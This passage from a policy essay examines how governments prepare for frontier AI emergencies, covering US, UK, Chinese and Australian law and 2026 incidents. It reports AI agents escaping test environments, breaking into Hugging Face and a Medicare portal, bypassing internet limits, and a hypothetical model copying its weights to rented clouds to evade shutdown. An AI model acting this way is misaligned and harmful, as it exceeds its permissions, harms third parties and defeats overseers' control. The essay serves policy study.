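OpenAI proposes a middle course in which CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before release and recommend safeguards, but could not block their release. The developer would publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed a legal deadline because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty. This protects companies from endless delays, but a government could in effect remove the requirement by underfunding CAISI. OpenAI therefore wants Congress to fund CAISI properly and make it permanent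 before giving it this job.

### Definitions that an agency can update

A law on frontier models has to define them, and any fixed number goes out of date, as the $100 million cutoff in SB 1047 did. An earlier version of that bill would have let regulators update the definition more easily. Winter and Bullock think the fixed cutoff was probably meant to reassure start-ups that the law would never apply to them, which an agency free to change the definition could not promise.

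Governments have since struck this balance differently. SB 53 has a state department recommend new definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them. The EU lets the Commission change the computing threshold, but the Act still regulates individual models instead of the companies that make them. This has already caused confusion, because it is often unclear whether a company that modifies a model has made a new one with its own legal duties. Trump's order is the most flexible, since the NSA can change the threshold at any time, but it is also the hardest for a company to plan around, because the threshold is secret.

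Flexible definitions cost taxpayers little, but they transfer power from elected legislators to officials. Recent US Supreme Court decisions have limited how much of this power Congress may give away. A legislature can reduce the problem by setting the rule's purpose and the range within which an agency may move the threshold, and by requiring the agency to publish its reasons.

### Security and staff

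Protecting model weights from theft keeps other options open. If a closed model turns out to be dangerous before release, its developer can hold it back while people prepare. That option disappears if a foreign government or criminal group already has a copy. Winter and Bullock recommend detailed voluntary security standards, which the government could make a condition of federal contracts, as the Defense Department already does with its cybersecurity certification. The government would also share intelligence about who is trying to steal the models.

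The claim of a negligible burden is least convincing for this measure. Writing a standard is cheap, but small developers may struggle to meet a strict one, and no company can yet reach RAND's highest level. A government that wants the option of demanding such security later should probably pay for some of the research.

Every other tool depends on people who understand the technology, and Winter and Bullock call hiring the most important factor. They want governments to employ more experts than they currently need, as a reserve for emergencies. The leading example is the UK's AI Security Institute. Bullock notes that it receives ten times as much funding as its US counterpart, CAISI, although the UK has a much smaller economy and AI industry.

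Governments can't recruit enough AI experts through pay alone, because AI companies can offer many times a government salary. Winter and Bullock suggest looser hiring rules and a "reserve corps" of private experts whom the US government could call on in an emergency. They recommend that the EU resist political pressure to share out jobs between nationalities. OpenAI wants to make it easier for AI researchers to spend a period in government. These researchers would bring current knowledge, but a tester who expects to return to the industry may be reluctant to upset a future employer, so agencies would need rules on conflicts of interest. Trump's June order expands one hiring route, for cybersecurity specialists. This suits the order's narrow focus but would do little to recruit biology experts.

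### Would a ban on state AI laws remove options?

In June 2025 members of Congress tried to use a large budget bill to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. A later version cut the ban to five years and applied it only to states that accepted certain federal broadband money. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

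Winter and Bullock agree that the federal government should eventually have the main responsibility for frontier models, but they object to banning state laws before a federal law replaces them. Congress passes few laws, so it would be unlikely to repeal the ban or pass a federal law soon. If a dangerous capability appeared in the meantime, neither level of government could respond quickly with a new rule. They add that Congress had never overridden nearly all state laws on a new technology without first deciding how to regulate it.

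The technology industry replies that 50 sets of rules would be costly and confusing. Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), gives the example of laws that make companies check users' ages while restricting the personal data they can collect to do so (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). States may also define AI products differently, and small firms can least afford to sort out the differences. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131. CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that assumes AI would spread faster.

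Schruers has identified a real problem, but his example is about protecting children online, and most of the 131 laws do not regulate how companies develop frontier models. For those models, Winter and Bullock call the worry about a patchwork "almost purely hypothetical" and advise Congress to wait until it knows which state laws are burdensome. This is also a "not yet" objection, so it deserves the same test as the others. Conflicting rules would cause harm gradually, through legal bills and delayed products, and Congress could end most of that harm by overriding the rules later. Waiting to override state laws is therefore safer than waiting to regulate a dangerous model, which might cause harm that no later law could undo.

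But if Congress is too slow to repeal a bad ban, it may also be too slow to override bad state laws. Opponents of a ban answer that Congress usually overrides state laws in the same bill that creates federal ones, so it could do both at once.

The Trump administration has meanwhile tried to discourage state AI laws without going through Congress. An executive order in December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court, and withheld some broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considered too onerous. In Utah, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia proposed a bill much like SB 53, requiring published safety plans, incident reports within 15 days and whistleblower protections. It passed a House committee without dissent. In February 2026 the White House told the state's Senate leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the Senate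 (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Utah therefore went without the information about frontier models that the bill would have provided, and no federal law provided it instead.

### The federal bill under revision

Members of Congress have since moved towards combining the two steps. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted a bill that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). That month, 203 state lawmakers signed a letter against a three-year freeze. Fiefia, who signed it, later called three years "a lifetime in AI".

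Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, with Trahan among its sponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that vary with the size of the developer and include independent audits, incident reports and continuing risk assessments. The bill applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, but would not affect states' general laws or their rules to protect children.

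It would also let the commerce secretary issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict a frontier model, including its use inside the company, if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Winter and Bullock deliberately left this power off their list because a government could abuse it. Such an order could take effect long before Congress could pass a law, but the secretary would need good enough evidence to justify it, which audits, incident reports and government testing are meant to provide.

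On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the problem of who would decide which of two laws is more protective. One state might demand faster incident reports and another stricter audits, and a developer would have to satisfy both. The revised bill would leave states free to go further than the federal law, but would give the industry only part of the uniformity it wants.

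Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats will control both houses of the new Congress in January 2027. Sponsors will then have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed, and Trump will still be able to veto it.

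## How can a government prepare without knowing which scenario will come?

No government has the staff to build auditing schemes, testing laboratories, secure channels and emergency powers all at once, so governments have to choose. The usual way is to predict which dangers are most likely and most damaging, and prepare for those. Another way is to look for responses that would help in many different futures, without deciding which future is most likely.

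### What a risk register leaves out

A *risk register* is a list of possible emergencies that officials rank by likelihood and impact. The UK bases its register on the National Security Risk Assessment. According to Mengesha and colleagues, this assessment excludes emerging risks that are more than two years away or that officials consider less likely than once in 100,000 years. They cite publications from 2018 and 2021 for these limits, so the government may have changed them since.

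Two years is little time to make a law. If officials can't list a danger until it is two years away, a legislature that takes as long as New York's did with the RAISE Act (22 months) has only two months to spare.

The likelihood limit is low, at once in 100,000 years, or a chance of 0.001 per cent a year. The median expert's estimate for a major human-caused epidemic in 2028 is 0.3 per cent, which is 300 times as high. But officials need an estimate before they can compare a risk with the limit or rank it against floods and power cuts. For a model that escapes human control, they have almost no past cases to count and experts disagree widely, so it is easy to leave the risk out.

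The register lists AI as a chronic risk, a slow pressure that makes other problems worse. That gives officials little reason to plan for a sudden AI emergency. A high ranking doesn't guarantee a good plan either. The UK had prepared for influenza when COVID-19 arrived.

### Planning for many futures

The future of AI is a case of *deep uncertainty*, meaning that experts cannot agree on the probabilities of the possible outcomes. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, reports that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has described several paths for AI up to 2030, ranging from a plateau to faster progress. The OECD did not assign probabilities to these paths and said current evidence could not rule any of them out.

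Planners in US defence, financial supervision and Dutch flood protection already ask how well each option would perform across many futures. Suppose a government considers eight scenarios that would each do the same damage. One preparation would prevent all the damage in the first scenario and none in the other seven. Another would prevent 40 per cent of the damage in all eight. The first preparation is better only if its scenario has more than a 40 per cent chance of being the one that happens. If experts' estimates of that chance range from 5 to 60 per cent, the second is the safer choice.

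The UK government has two parts of such an approach. Its National Capabilities Assessment checks what the state could do in an emergency, and in 2026 it covered all 23 of the UK's national response capabilities. The Government Office for Science has also published five scenarios for AI in 2030, including a "Slow Burn" and a "Take-off". But the assessment has no set of AI scenarios to work from, and the 2030 scenarios don't specify what the government would need to be able to do in each one. Mengesha and colleagues propose connecting the two through what they call capability-based planning.

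### From scenarios to response capabilities

The method starts with four kinds of threat: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. Each threat has three yes-or-no features, which give eight combinations, and the aim is to find a scenario for each combination. For cyberattacks, the features are whether anyone intends the harm, whether only a few actors have the AI capability, and whether the AI acts without human approval. OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face would fit one combination (unintended, few actors, no approval). A criminal gang that uses a widely available model and approves each step would fit another. If several scenarios fit a combination, the more severe ones are included.

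This procedure is meant to stop planners from filling the list with whatever worries them at the time. The US government once drew up 15 national planning scenarios, 12 of them about terrorism, which skewed the list of response capabilities that officials derived from the scenarios. Someone still has to choose the threats and the features, but readers can see those choices and object to them.

The next step is to list what a government might do. Each response capability is an action applied to a target, such as "contain" applied to "computing power". Mengesha and colleagues list 65. Raters then take every pairing of a response capability with a scenario and answer three yes-or-no questions:

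- Does the scenario create a need for this response capability?
- Could a competent government improvise it in time, without specific preparation?
- Would the response fail without it because nothing could replace it?

Raters also score each measure from 1 to 3 on its effect and on the harm it does. For effect, 1 means negligible and 3 means a major change in the course of the crisis. For harm, 1 means the measure takes only money and effort, and 3 means it does damage that lasts for years or falls on people who faced little of the danger. Raters must write down their reasons before scoring.

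A measure's value depends on when the government uses it, so raters also set a time for its use. They choose the earliest point when the need exists, a well-meaning government would know about it and agree to act, and the measure could still reach its target. The ratings therefore account for the time a government takes to notice the need.

Finally, the government picks a decision rule and counts the scenarios in which each response capability satisfies it. The pilot compared five rules.

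| Rule | A response capability counts in a scenario if |
|---|---|
| No regret | it has at least a partial effect and does no severe harm |
| Decisive only | it has a major effect and does no severe harm |
| Do no harm | it has at least a partial effect and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | it has at least a partial effect and nothing can replace it |
| Worst case | it meets the load-bearing rule and the scenario threatens human survival |

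### One scenario: a model on rented computers

Mengesha and colleagues give the example of an unreleased frontier model that copies itself to rented cloud computers. They ask who would detect it, which agency would take charge and what legal powers could stop it, but do not answer these questions. The details and ratings that follow are invented to illustrate the method.

Suppose that on Monday the model copies its weights out of the developer's network and rents computers from three cloud companies, one of them abroad. On Wednesday the developer finds the transfer in its logs and tells the government. By the following Monday the copies are breaking into other companies to get money for more computers.

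The developer will probably detect the copying first, although a cloud company could detect it sooner if it knew what to look for. Officials can't order anything before Wednesday, so raters judge a shutdown order as of that day. Monitoring has to be running before the model escapes.

| Response capability | Needed? | Could be improvised? | Irreplaceable? | Effect | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
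| Monitor cloud computers for copies | Yes | No | Yes | 3 | 2 |
| Cut off the rented computers | Yes | No | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| Act jointly with foreign governments | Yes | No | Yes | 2 | 1 |
| Warn hospitals and power companies | Yes | Yes | No | 2 | 1 |
| Screen orders for DNA | No | – | – | – | – |

The "no regret" rule covers the first four. If the scenario threatens human survival, the "worst case" rule also covers the first three. The warning can wait until Wednesday, but the government has to prepare the other three in advance.

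Cutting off the computers scores only 2 because of a convention in the method. When raters score a response capability, they assume that the measures it depends on are missing and that the measures that follow it are in place. They therefore score cutting off the computers as if there were no monitoring, in which case officials would not know where all the copies were. Monitoring scores 3 because raters assume that someone can act on what it finds. The convention stops raters from crediting one measure with another's effects, but it can also hide cases where two measures are worth little unless a government has both.

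In a crisis, an AI developer might call a cybersecurity agency, an AI institute, the police or an intelligence service, and each might assume that another was in charge. Mengesha and colleagues recommend naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis beforehand, which costs very little.

### What the pilot found

The pilot covered 13 of the 65 response capabilities. Mengesha and colleagues did the ratings themselves and rated each capability at most twice. They say they treat the results as tentative.

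All but one of the 13 response capabilities generally needed preparation. For loss of control, a capability was needed but could not be improvised in 62 per cent of pairings, compared with 57 for concentration of power, 38 for biology and 36 for cyberattacks. The higher figure for loss of control is plausible, because governments already have public health bodies and cybersecurity agencies, but no office has experience of recapturing a runaway model. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities were irreplaceable, so a government that had built 11 of them might still fail.

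Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked first or close to it under most rules. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that, if this holds up, a government could start on both before deciding how much risk to accept. However, the rules are not fully independent, because four of the five accept any measure with at least a partial effect and so will tend to favour the same broadly useful measures. The fifth, "decisive only", requires a major effect and gave a very different result. Containing AI systems already in use met that standard in 32 per cent of scenarios, the highest share. Mobilising institutions helps in almost any crisis, but it met the standard in only 4 per cent of scenarios.

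The pilot also found that the containment measures, alone among the 13, were useful only in scenarios that threaten human survival. They apply to computing power, models, systems in use and infrastructure. A government that wants to prepare for the worst case could therefore start with these few measures, though some of the 52 unrated response capabilities might need to be added.

The method still relies partly on probabilities. Counting every scenario once treats all of them as equally important, and keeping the more severe scenario for each combination biases the library towards disasters. The library also fits the government's "Take-off" world much better than "Slow Burn", in which only 14 per cent of the scenarios could occur. Someone who expects slow progress could reasonably say the pilot overstates the need.

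The share of scenarios in which a response capability helps is a rough guide to the chance that it will fit the problem, but officials still have to estimate the cost of building it and the probability of needing it, and decide when to start. The main practical obstacle is labour, because 65 response capabilities and 28 scenarios make 1,820 pairings, each requiring several judgements. One rater's opinion of a power that no state has ever used is also only an informed guess.

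### Could the US stop the model?

In June 2024, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran the US government's first exercise on AI incidents with private companies. HSToday's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise* reports that more than 50 specialists spent four hours talking through a cyberattack involving an AI system. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended adding AI incidents to existing response plans, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

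On 16 October 2026, CISA, the NSA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. The practices cover the rented-computer scenario quite closely. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* says the agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. The AI system is the source of such an incident, whereas in an ordinary cyber incident a computer system is the target. If a hacker tricked the model into copying itself, the agencies would not count that as the primary cause of a control incident, because they treat the trick as an instruction.

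Under the practices, companies should watch the channels through which a model could copy its weights, prepare to shut agents down, and check that the controls work before restarting them. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, companies should send legally required cyber reports to CISA and voluntarily report control incidents to an NSA centre and the standards institute's AI centre. A Californian developer may also have to inform the state. Unless the agencies have already agreed who leads, they could end up arguing about it on the Wednesday call.

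Officials may not need special powers to stop the copies. A cloud company that believes a runaway model is using its computers has good reasons to close the account. Legal powers matter if the company doubts the evidence, refuses to act or can't be reached in time.

*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a LawAI memo written while President Biden's AI order was in force, ranks the Defense Production Act first among the laws that might help. The Act, which dates from the Korean War, lets the president gather information (the power Biden relied on), put government contracts ahead of others, and allocate materials, services and facilities. Government guidance allows officials to use the last two powers against cyberattacks.

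A president could probably use the Act to secure cloud computing for the government's own response, but using it to take computers away from a runaway model would be much bolder. No president has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War, and during COVID-19 the government used its priority power to get masks and ventilators made, not to stop anyone from doing something. When LawAI wrote, the Act was due to expire in September 2025, so a plan that relies on it also relies on Congress to keep renewing it.

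LawAI also lists export controls, but these generally don't apply to software that anyone can download, so they would be little use against an open-weight model. The emergency order in the FRONTIER Act would be a more direct tool, but Congress has not passed the bill.

### The British argument over a "kill switch"

The UK has openly debated whether its government has the powers to intervene in an AI crisis. In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, concluded that it did not, according to Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*. Labour MP Alex Sobel then tried to add such a power to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. *Alex Sobel's amendment* would allow regulations that let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre, or of AI systems in it, during "an AI security or operational emergency". Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate*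 (2026) records an argument made to MPs that most people would be surprised to learn there was "no big red button".

The government rejected a similar proposal from the House of Lords in September 2026. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue AI* (2026) quotes the government's reply that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", and that blocking models in the UK would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere. This is a good argument against relying on a shutdown power alone, since in the rented-computer scenario a British order could not reach the foreign cloud company. But the order could still remove the copies running in Britain, and if every country rejected the power for this reason, no country could remove the copies running within its borders. A stronger objection is that ministers might abuse the power.

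Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets ministers make temporary regulations in an emergency, may already be a partial substitute for a specific shutdown power. Lord Clement-Jones, who proposed the Lords amendment, said only that the government lacked a "clear" power to order a shutdown. Government lawyers could settle beforehand whether the Act would allow one and, if so, draft the regulations.

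Detection is a problem too. Under the bill, Ofcom would regulate data centres, which would have to report cyber incidents to it and to the National Cyber Security Centre within 24 hours and submit a full report within 72 hours, according to BCLP's *Data centre investment in the UK* (2026). But a model that rents computers and pays its bills looks like a customer, so the data centre may not realise it has anything to report.

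The government has since taken some steps. On 12 October it said that the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute were working out how to respond to incidents involving autonomous agents (HSF Kramer, *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)*, 2026). Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, objected that the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" (ITPro, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). Later that month the government proposed a clause that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems (Smith, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, 2026). Inspection could help officials notice a dangerous model earlier, but the power to inspect would not by itself let them shut one down.

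### China's four phases

China has started to add AI to its existing general system for emergencies. Its Emergency Response Law divides the work into prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) notes that the national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security, along with earthquakes and infectious diseases, among the dangers that require monitoring and prevention. The UK's register, by contrast, treats AI as a chronic risk.

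In September 2025 a Chinese standards committee issued guidelines that apply the four phases to generative AI services. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend that companies monitor their models' inputs and outputs in real time. Monitoring would help when criminals misuse a chatbot, but it would help much less if a copy of the model were running outside the company's computers, because the company could no longer see what the copy was doing.

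Zhang and colleagues think China's preparations for catastrophic risks remain underdeveloped, since its AI rules mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems. They recommend making developers adopt if-then commitments, which would supply the missing detail for the first two phases. They also suggest that cloud companies and the authorities jointly monitor for signs that a model is copying itself, and that cloud companies cut off its access to computing power if it does. China has the most complete framework of the three countries on paper, but because these measures are only proposals, it may not have a working way to stop the model.

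A milder case in early 2026 showed that Chinese regulators can move quickly. After companies and local governments rushed to adopt OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, central regulators restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies over worries about data security. But the state was giving orders to its own organisations, which is easier than finding hidden copies on private or foreign computers.

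### Responding across borders

A model that can rent computers in several countries can keep running despite a response by any one of them, and few governments have practised responding together. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), whose writing team was mostly from research institutions in Beijing, assessed 24 countries. About 40 per cent had relatively stable arrangements for responding to AI incidents and recovering from them. Only seven had such arrangements for warning other countries, sharing cases and holding joint exercises. The assessment used public information up to 31 August 2026, so it excludes any secret plans and the measures that the US and UK announced in October.

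## Have plans made in advance worked when the event came?

Few governments have practised for an AI emergency, but real events have tested governments' plans for other emergencies. In 2026, AI incidents also tested what governments and companies had prepared for AI.

### Influenza, MERS and home taping

Mengesha and colleagues recount that an influenza pandemic was at the top of the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020. Officials had picked roughly the right emergency years ahead, but they planned for a virus that behaved like influenza and did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19.

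One wrong assumption of this kind can make a plan fail. In an invented example, each infected person would infect three others if nothing were done, and the government isolates everyone as soon as they feel ill. If 10 per cent of infections come from people without symptoms, each person infects 0.3 others and the outbreak dies out, but if the share is 40 per cent, each person infects 1.2 others and the outbreak keeps growing.

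Despite this flaw, some of the preparation was still useful. Masks and gloves protect nurses from either virus, and the UK used equipment it had stockpiled for influenza. Mengesha and colleagues say the flaw made the response ineffective, which is too strong if it means that nothing carried over. An official review later recommended preparing for a wider range of scenarios and paying more attention to how they affect one another.

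Before COVID-19, South Korea had prepared a procedure for getting new diagnostic tests into use quickly, whatever disease came next. After an outbreak of MERS, a respiratory disease caused by another coronavirus, killed 38 people there in 2015, the government created an emergency route that let laboratories use a new test before its maker had completed the normal approval process. South Korea confirmed its first case of COVID-19 on 20 January 2020, and officials authorised the first commercial test through the emergency route on 4 February.

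The procedure saved time only at the approval step. Companies still had to design the tests and laboratories had to run them, so a country that copied only the legal route might gain little. The approval date also can't show how many deaths early testing prevented, because South Korea traced contacts and isolated patients on a large scale too.

The US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 was too closely tailored to the machines of its day. Record companies feared digital recorders, which could make perfect copies of copies. Congress required manufacturers to pay royalties on recorders and blank media, and to build in a system that let owners copy an original recording but not copy the copy. But the Act covered only devices whose main purpose was recording digital audio, which left out personal computers. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that it also did not cover the Rio, an early portable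 music player that took its songs from a computer. People copied music on a huge scale anyway, using machines the controls did not apply to.

Winter and Bullock think the US government's hands-off approach to the early internet has aged better than the Act. The comparison is a good argument against writing detailed technical rules early, but not against hiring experts, which doesn't require guessing which machine people will use.

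### A restricted release that no law required

In April 2026 Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview off general sale because of its ability to find software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so they could find and repair flaws in their own software first.

Anthropic acted before any government did, and no US law required it to. It could act because it had tested the model before release. It also followed an old custom among security researchers, who usually tell a software maker about a flaw privately and allow time for a fix before making the flaw public.

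US officials mostly improvised. Leicht reports in *Locked Down* that they stopped Anthropic from widening access to Glasswing and told OpenAI to hold off on releasing its GPT-5.6 models, though no statute covered such decisions. He thinks the companies complied partly because they feared something worse and partly because their own products increasingly alarmed them. Trump's executive order of 2 June then set up a voluntary procedure for early government access. But before officials had worked out the details, they put export controls on another Anthropic model, Fable 5, apparently as part of the 19-day shutdown that De Mooy describes.

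Leicht is a commentator, and his claim that the administration overreacted because it felt left out is his interpretation. Still, the sequence of events suggests that a half-finished procedure does not stop officials from using whatever powers they already have.

The restricted release gave defenders some time, but its effect is hard to measure because nobody can count the attacks it may have prevented. The head start was short, since GPT-5.5 soon matched Mythos Preview on several cyber tests.

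### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI did not work out that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. It said so the next day in a post quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*.

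OpenAI could have noticed the danger much earlier. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the behaviour that led to the attack emerged in the company's research environment in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

California already required some planning for such events. Under SB 53, large developers must publish a framework describing how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, as Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53* explains. But they must report a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury, and they must also report some cases in which a model deceives its developer. It is doubtful whether they would have to report a break-in during an evaluation that caused no physical harm.

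OpenAI has since asked California to amend SB 53, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The change would require developers to monitor models "under training or evaluation" for conduct that could get past another organisation's security. The request suggests that SB 53 did not clearly require this. The change may also benefit OpenAI, because its competitors would have to pay for the same monitoring.

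On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for failing to secure and monitor its tests. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he relied on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, and that he said the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that he had singled it out for a problem that every major developer has identified. If Bonta wins, general laws that predate modern AI will have proved useful against it, but a lawsuit filed four months after an attack is a slow way to make a company safer.

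No public body had a standing duty to find out what went wrong. OpenAI brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, and asked two independent organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how the agents had behaved (OpenAI, 2026). The two organisations published 91 pages on 26 August. But OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The signs OpenAI missed in May and June fell outside that period, so the public has to rely on the company's own account of them.

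Leicht mentions an alternative that people often propose, an AI board similar to the US National Transportation Safety Board. The NTSB investigates plane crashes and can compel people to provide evidence, but it does not regulate airlines. A similar board for AI could have set its own scope and started work in July.

Even the sponsors of state AI laws doubted that legislation could keep up with AI. On 4 September Wiener and the legislators behind New York's and Illinois's laws asked the leading developers to negotiate an independently verified agreement on the pace of development. Their reason, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), was that advances would probably "exceed the current speed of government action".

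### Ninety-two days in Australia

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It retrieved some non-public data, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. The public learned of this in late September, when SBS News reported Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's disclosure in *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

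Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released on 23 November. The number of days in the table is calculated from its dates.

| What happened | Period | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI recorded the breach | 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 |
| OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 |
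| The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity and AI safety bodies found out | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

OpenAI sent its email at 2.42am on a Thursday to an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff checked the inbox only once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026), and missed the message that day. The agency's security team found it on Friday afternoon, began to verify it on Monday and confirmed the flaw on Tuesday.

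Of the 92 days, 83 had passed before the email reached the inbox, so a perfect response in Canberra would have saved nine days at most.

At a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone. He said it had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. The government therefore depended on a foreign company to notice the breach and report it voluntarily.

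Officials had foreseen the general danger. In 2024 the national auditor found Services Australia's arrangements for managing cyber incidents only "partly effective" (GovTech Review, *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident*, 2024), and the agency agreed to ten recommendations. Before the June breach, the Protective Security Policy Framework's *Policy Advisory* warned government bodies that frontier AI would create a "vulnerability storm" by making known flaws and outdated systems more dangerous. The main advice was to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI (iTnews, *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*).

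This advice fitted the breach. Kwon described it as "not super-sophisticated", which suggests ordinary security work might have prevented it. But advice to agencies could not require AI developers to report incidents. In April the Australian Government's *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026) had said established laws would remain the foundation for dealing with AI risks. The Australian Federal Police later said they had received no formal report of a crime and had not started an investigation. The government then had to consider whether to create a duty to report such incidents.

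On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review it had ordered after the breach. It plans a new regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report incidents quickly or for refusing independent checks of their models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The review also suggested making it a crime for a developer to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from causing harm. However, EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations call for officials only to consider reporting deadlines, and set no start date. The bill is due in parliament in 2027. The government had decided to legislate on AI in July, before it knew about the breach, so it already had a bill in preparation to which it could add the new duties.

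A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. If a 72-hour limit like New York's had started when OpenAI recorded the breach on 12 August, the government would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier. Under California's 15-day limit, it would have heard 14 days earlier. Neither limit would have shortened the first 54 days, before OpenAI noticed the breach. Shortening that period would have required OpenAI to monitor its agents during training and testing, or Services Australia to detect the intruder itself.

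OpenAI found the breach only by searching its old records after the attack on Hugging Face. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that the company told the inquiry it would in future notify the people affected immediately and monitor new models more closely during training. By then it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of similar incidents, and the search was costing it over $500,000 a day. Monitoring would also have cost money, but it would have revealed the problem in time to stop it.

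### OpenAI's pauses in training

OpenAI's most drastic response was to stop some of its own work. On 7 August 2026 it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the critical level for cyberattacks, and it paused internal work on the model wherever that work did not meet stricter controls (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*). On 18 August it announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

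A broader pause followed in September. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past limits on its internet access, and OpenAI stopped that run. By 25 September the company had said it would also pause all other tool-based training, evaluation and use of its most capable models, as Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Associated Press instead linked the broader pause to incidents over the summer in which agents probed US government websites.

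No law required OpenAI to pause, and Congress had not given any official a power designed for ordering a pause. OpenAI did have its own plan, in the form of the capability thresholds in its safety framework. The pause of 7 August fits an if-then commitment well, because OpenAI restricted work on a model that might have crossed a threshold. Incidents prompted the later pauses more than test scores did, which supports Painter's proposal that incidents should also be able to trigger a rule.

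If Press Trust of India is right about the trigger, OpenAI began a general pause within five days of the September incident. Before the Hugging Face attack, no one had responded to warning signs for weeks. The company was more alert by September, and the earlier pause had given it some practice in stopping work.

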